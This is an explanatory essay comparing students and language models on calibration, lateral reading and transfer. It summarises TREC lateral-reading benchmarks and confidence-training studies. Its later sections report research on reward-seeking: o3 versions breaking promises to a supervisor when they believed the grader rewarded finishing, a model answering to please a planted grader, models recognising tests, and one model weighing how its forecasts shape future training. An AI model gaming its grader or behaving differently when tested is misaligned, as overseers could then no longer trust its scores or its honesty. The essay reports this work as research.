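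Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma model not to be swayed by repetition. They trained a copy of the model on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one repeated a table. For both prompts, the copy learned to give the answer probabilities that the original model gave when the table was not repeated. This training used only newspapers and individuals as sources.

The researchers then tested the copy on government agencies and social media accounts, with an instruction to consider credibility. Repetition shifted its preference by 7 points, compared with 33 for the original model. This is good evidence of near transfer, since the sources were new but the format was the same. However, the copy learned only to keep the original model's preferences, so if the original wrongly favoured a government agency, the copy would too.

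### Asking the questions a fact-checker would ask

Lateral reading starts with deciding what to find out. *ReadProbe* (2023), an early demonstration, used a language model to suggest questions about a text and answer them from web searches. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology then hosted two rounds of a competition for such systems at its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC).

*Overview of the TREC 2024 Lateral Reading Track*, by Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, describes the first round. For each of 50 news articles, systems wrote ten questions that a reader should ask before trusting the article. Human assessors graded each question from −1 (flawed) to 4 (excellent). A question scored 3 or 4 only if its answer could change how trustworthy a reader found the article.

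The best system, based on GPT-4o, averaged 2.8. GPT-4 averaged 1.9 with the same instructions as the assessors, and 2.1 with a worked example added. Some low-scoring questions were relevant to the article's subject but not to its credibility. *Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a question about which laws protect whistleblowers, for an article about a Facebook whistleblower.

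Finding documents to answer the questions was easier, and even a simple keyword search did reasonably well. But it failed when a question lacked context. Asking whether a "100-page report from Moab City" existed returned nothing useful until a language model added names from the news story. Students have the same problem when their search terms are poor. Judging the results was harder for at least one small model, which agreed with the assessors only slightly more often than chance and rated too many documents as useful.

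### Reports for readers

The second round, called DRAGUN, also asked systems to write a report of up to 250 words on what a reader should know before deciding whether to trust an article. *Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke) describes how three assessors used the open web to investigate each of 30 articles, sometimes for hours. One of them then combined their findings into a list of questions and answers. Essential questions were worth 4 points, useful ones 2 and minor ones 1.

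One essential question for an article in the technology publication *The Verge* was what *The Verge* is. The question had three answers, covering the publication's owner, political leaning and record with fact-checkers. Each answer was worth a third of the question's 4 points, and a report that partly covered one earned half of that third, or 0.67 points. The organisers divided each report's total points by the maximum possible, so a perfect report scored 1.

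These are some of the results:

| Task | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Perplexity Deep Research | 0.354 |
| Questions | GPT-5, asked directly for ten questions | 0.307 |
| Questions | ChatGPT 5 Pro Deep Research | 0.231 |
| Reports | Organisers' own system, using GPT-4.1 | 0.230 |
| Reports | System that favoured trustworthy websites | 0.078 |

The two Deep Research products search the web before answering, and they received the same instructions as the assessors. One came first, but the other scored lower than GPT-5 did with a simple prompt, so access to search didn't guarantee better questions.

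The reports seldom contradicted the assessors' answers. The top system scored only 0.013 for contradictions, and most of its lost points came from omissions. According to *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026), the system in the last row found more trustworthy websites by including each site's trust score in its ranking. It used a smaller model than the top system, so its low score doesn't show that the ranking hurt it, but better sources weren't enough to produce a good report.

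These scores probably make the systems look worse than they are. The reports were short and could cite only a fixed collection of web pages, while the assessors had searched the whole web. The assessors also disagreed about what to ask. In the 2024 round, two assessors' lists of questions about the same article shared only 16.5% of their distinct words on average, after Zhang removed very common ones. An assessor's list and a model's shared 16.9%, and two models' lists shared 21.0%.

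By this measure, the models' questions were at least as close to an assessor's as another assessor's were. Shared words are a poor guide to shared meaning, but the result shows why a human score is needed for comparison. The DRAGUN results don't include one, so it is unclear whether 0.354 is far below what a fact-checker working alone would score.

Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026), in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems*, combined the best-matching questions from all the systems and found that together they covered most of what the assessors wanted for most articles. Current systems can produce many of the right questions, but each system misses different ones, so there is room for improvement.

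### A small experiment that would test transfer

DRAGUN measured how well systems help readers judge an article, but it didn't score the systems' own judgements. The persuasion experiments did measure which sources models relied on, but the researchers chose all the text. None of these studies gave a model live search and scored whether it relied on the right sites. They also didn't train a model on fact-checkers' searches in one subject and test it in another, which would be the closest counterpart to teaching students lateral reading and testing whether it transfers.

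Some of the preparation for such an experiment has been done. DRAGUN's assessors were told to keep their browser tabs open or take notes as they investigated, and Zhang and colleagues propose using assessors' work to train models. DRAGUN's thirty articles are probably too few to fine-tune an existing model, but a few hundred recorded investigations might be enough.

The smallest useful experiment would compare two copies of the same model, both with a search tool. Researchers would train one on recordings of fact-checkers investigating health websites, including their search terms, the results they skipped, the pages they opened and their conclusions. They would train the other on the same websites and conclusions, but with explanations based only on the page itself. Any difference between the copies would come from the search method, not from extra practice with health websites. A third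 copy, with instructions on lateral reading in its prompt but no additional training, would show whether training adds anything beyond instructions.

All the copies would then judge live websites about personal finance, half of them trustworthy and half not. Fact-checkers who had not produced the training recordings should choose the sites, so that the test doesn't match the lessons too closely. The selection should include plain-looking but trustworthy sites and polished but untrustworthy ones, so that a copy relying on appearance would do badly. The sites should also be new or obscure, because a model may have learned in pretraining who runs a well-known one. Running the test once without search would show how much the model had already learned about the sites.

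Each copy would state the probability that a site is trustworthy, and the researchers would count how many good and bad sites it accepted. If a copy accepted 80% of 100 good sites and 40% of 100 bad ones, the standard error of its discernment (the difference between those rates) would be √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100), or about 6 points. If the two copies' errors were independent, their discernment would have to differ by about 18 points for researchers to distinguish the difference from chance. With 400 sites of each kind, that threshold would fall to about 9 points, and testing both copies on the same sites should lower it further.

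If the copy trained on fact-checkers' searches accepted more good sites and fewer bad ones than the other copy, it would have learned something about judging sources that carries over to a new subject. If it accepted fewer of both, it might only have learned to reject more sites, whatever their quality. It might also search more without reaching better conclusions, as many students did after lateral reading lessons. The researchers could then check its search records to see whether it had chosen poor search terms or misjudged what it found.

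## Where does the comparison between students and models break down?

The comparison works best for scoring rules and test design, which depend mostly on arithmetic, and less well for how learning happens. A model in training gets far more feedback than any student, can't ignore a reward, and often contains better information about its accuracy than its answers show. The comparison is least reliable for tests of honesty, because training can teach a model to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward.

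### Thousands of graded answers instead of four

Language models can get far more practice than students. The psychology students that Karaca and colleagues followed predicted four exam grades in a semester, and even Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers made only 2,200 judgements. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes a small training run of 100 steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 answers to every prompt. That makes 51,200 graded answers, about 23 times the number of judgements the volunteers made.

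A student who tries a question again remembers the last attempt, but the model answers each prompt 16 times without seeing its other answers. The training method then compares the 16 answers and makes the better ones more likely.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers learned nearly everything from the first session's feedback, so a shortage of feedback was not what held them back. They probably learned this quickly because people can read that they were overconfident and apply the lesson at once. Reinforcement learning gives a model no such message and instead adjusts its weights in many small steps.

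How fast people learn and the point at which they stop improving are therefore poor guides to training models. Long practice with feedback did not improve discrimination in Haddara and Rahnev's participants, but Damani and colleagues' confidence reward improved it in a model. The amount of practice may explain some of that difference, but the model may also have had more information about its own accuracy to report.

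### A reward that the learner can't ignore

A reward affects students only if they notice it, believe in it and care about it. Ruthig and Kroke suspected that students found an offer of five extra points too good to be true. Hope can lead a weak student to predict a B-plus whatever the teacher offers, a cautious student may leave a blank where guessing would raise the expected score, and a tired student may stop trying.

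Training changes a model's weights directly, whether or not anything in the model represents the reward. Researchers write about models' "motivations", but *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses the word for features inside the model that influence its output, without claiming that models feel desires as people do.

A disappointing classroom trial of incentives is therefore weak evidence that the same incentive would fail in a model. However, scoring mistakes matter more for models than for students. Beginners at UCL chose confidence levels that suited stricter penalties than those they faced, so a small error in the marking scheme might hardly have changed what they did. When Tan and colleagues doubled the Brier penalty, a small model lost more than half of its right answers on hard questions.

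### What each learner can report about its own knowledge

A teacher has to ask students how sure they are. Researchers can also give a model the same question several times and check how often its answers agree, as Steyvers and colleagues did. The confidence that models stated was less informative than this agreement. Before training, the two models they tested mostly gave confidence scores of 85%, 90% or 95%.

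Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, looked inside a model to see what confidence training changes. They trained it on factual questions with the same reward that Damani and colleagues used. Calibration error fell from 0.38 to 0.05, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. In a separate comparison, the share of wrong answers that the model gave with more than 50% confidence fell from 88.5% to 3.2%.

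A language model processes text in a series of layers, and Guo and colleagues examined each layer's activity as the model produced a confidence score. Before training, the model gave high scores to both right and wrong answers. Afterwards, it gave low scores to many wrong answers, but the overall pattern of activity had hardly changed. They conclude that the model already had a weak signal of its own reliability and that training led it to use that signal.

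They also trained a model to mark doubtful steps while it was still reasoning, which seems to have required something new. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score is 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 7*p* − 2 without the marker and 3.5*p* with it. Using the marker therefore raises the expected score when *p* is below about 57%.

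After this training, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59% across six sets of questions. This time, activity in the model's later layers changed substantially. Guo and colleagues infer that the model had to build a new internal state, but comparing activity patterns gives only indirect evidence of how a model works.

These results may explain why feedback improved discrimination in models but usually not in people. The art history students who got feedback on their confidence may have had no better signal to report, and only those who heard the lecture on art history discriminated better. The comparison with those students could still hold where a model lacks a usable signal, as may have been the case for some of Damani and colleagues' mathematics problems. The model might have to learn more about the subject before it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

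### Answering for the grader

Students learn what their teachers want, and schools teach to the test. A model can similarly learn what its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, usually a program or another model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

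Reward-seeking can occur without reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task but behaves as intended, only because it reasons that graders would probably catch the cheating and score it badly.

Such a model is hard to tell from an honest one, because both behave well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what models were taught about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's texts, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's texts swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted.

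Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it could not finish its task without it. The researchers tested an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from the same reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
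|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, on falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar result. The researchers also taught models that the grader preferred one harmless programming style and that users or developers preferred another. As training went on, the models chose the grader's preferred style more often. Their choices between other authorities' preferences changed much less, so they were not simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

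A student's grader is a person with a name and known opinions. Schoen, one of the researchers, says that models' "grader" isn't a human, yet models reason about it and search for it in their files. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

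It is unclear how common this is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make models reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the original result, because Olmo and o3 differ in many ways. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that models get before release.

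### When a model recognises a test

An ordinary honesty test rewards honest answers. If the models in the table took such a test and recognised this, the later model would look better, breaking 9% of its promises compared with the earlier model's 24%. But the later model broke 87% of its promises when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. A good score can therefore mean that a model is honest, or only that it is honest when it expects honesty to be rewarded.

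People also behave differently when they know someone is testing them. UCL's students were more cautious in real exams than in practice under the same marking scheme. But a model's tests may closely resemble its training, and it may have had many thousands of chances to learn what graders check.

Models can also recognise a test of reward-seeking. This is partly why Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. When they put such preferences in a prompt, GPT-5.5 in one case treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code in the user's preferred style. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

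Reading a model's written reasoning only partly reveals whether it is trying to satisfy a grader. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of cases but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions must have come without any mention of the grader. Researchers can also look for awareness of a grader in a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that used this method and found such awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8.

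In *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*, OpenAI reports that a model sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models, including how training might favour one forecast over another. If a model chose its forecast for its effect on later training rather than for its score, a proper scoring rule would no longer guarantee that the model reported the probability it believed.

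Reward-seeking does less harm to calibration on questions with known answers. A reward-seeking model and a truthful one should both report their real chance of being right. Their reports diverge when the grader can be fooled or when the reward-seeking model infers that nobody is grading.

### Varied practice and varied training

Teachers vary the examples so that students learn the general idea rather than the details of one exercise, and Perkins and Salomon listed varied practice among the conditions for transfer. Varied training may have an unwelcome effect on language models. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how reinforcement learning makes some of a model's traits more common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks,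 such as seeking reward.

Suppose a training run has room for 12,000 attempts. If they all involve one kind of task, the model can practice a trick that works only on that task up to 12,000 times. If they are split evenly among 100 kinds of task, the model can practice each such trick at most 120 times, but it can still practice a strategy that works on every task 12,000 times.

*Physics of RL* presents an earlier, simpler version of the same idea and explains when training should favour reward-seeking. The model being trained can handle each task either with a skill specific to that task or by reasoning about what the grader will reward. Whichever method earns more reward becomes more common, and the more the model uses a method, the faster it improves at it. A greater variety of tasks favours reasoning about the grader if that method starts with an advantage on average and carries over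 to new tasks at least as well as the specific skills do.

Reasoning about the grader can then prevail even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is varied enough. *Physics of RL* describes some of its own assumptions as strong and unrealistic, including that getting better at the task doesn't help a model that reasons about the grader. One reader replied that arithmetic probably generalises well too, though it isn't reward-seeking. Variety should favour any broadly useful strategy, good or bad. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that training might produce.

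The teaching advice and the warning about models can therefore both be right, because varied practice strengthens whatever succeeds across all the tasks. In the health lessons in Uganda, the exercises shared the ideas that the children were meant to learn. A model's training tasks may share both an intended skill and a grader with predictable weaknesses, so varying them may also teach the model to exploit those weaknesses.

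Varied training should help when the intended skill is the easiest strategy that works on every task. Calibration on factual questions comes close to meeting this condition, because answers are checked against a fixed list and a model gains little by learning what the grader favors. Steyvers and colleagues found that training on three subjects improved discrimination on new subjects more reliably than training on one. Learning to please the grader is more of a concern when the skill is judging sources or admitting mistakes, because another model may do the grading. If the grading model always scores cautious-sounding answers higher, practice on more subjects will mainly teach the trained model to sound cautious.

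Varying the graders as well as the subjects might stop a model from learning one grader's weaknesses, but the model might still work out what each new grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues warn that more varied training may not remove reward-seeking, because a competent reward-seeker can score as well as an honest model on every task.

Evidence also suggests that varied training can spread good behaviour beyond the situations it covers. OpenAI trained a model on realistic conversations about health, law, education and other subjects, rewarding traits such as honesty and intellectual humility. The model improved on a range of other alignment tests, which assess whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

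Samyani and Jozdien obtained similar results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, including on subjects left out of the training. The gains were much weaker in other models, perhaps because the training data were not good enough for them or because newer models had less room to improve. These gains are consistent with the teaching advice, but tests that reward honesty can't show how much of the improvement would remain if something else were rewarded.

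### Similar behaviour, different causes

The best argument against the comparison is that students and models can behave alike for different reasons, and those reasons determine how they behave later. Højmark and colleagues describe a program that developers rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end, and the program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Another program seemed to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them.

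The words "overconfident" and "humble" may mislead in the same way. When a student says "I don't know", we assume they have noticed a gap in their knowledge and would notice it again tomorrow. A model may say the same words because that answer earned more reward on similar questions in training. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that the language researchers use for models is probably holding back the science, and that better terms might match how training works more closely.

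This is a good reason to distrust predictions about transfer that are based only on how students learn. If varied practice helps students because it leads them to see a general principle, it may not help a model that is learning about its grader instead.

But many findings in education don't depend on how the learner works, so they apply without assuming that a model has knowledge, doubt or motives like a person's. A proper scoring rule rewards honest confidence, and a test with only false claims rewards rejecting every claim, whether a student or a language model is answering.

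I find this reply convincing for scoring and measurement, but it has a limit that applies to students as well.

A scoring rule rewards confidence that matches the grader's verdict, which may be wrong. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and 70% of wrong ones, because they sound plausible. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has a 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88% chance of being accepted. Under the Brier score, reporting 88% confidence gives the best expected score, so the rule would train a student or a model to be overconfident by 28 points.

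The arithmetic also applies only to answers that someone grades. A student who has learned to admit ignorance may keep doing so in ungraded settings, out of habit or fear of embarrassment in front of a friend. Højmark and colleagues point out that without a grader, nothing ensures that a reward-seeking model behaves as its developers intended.
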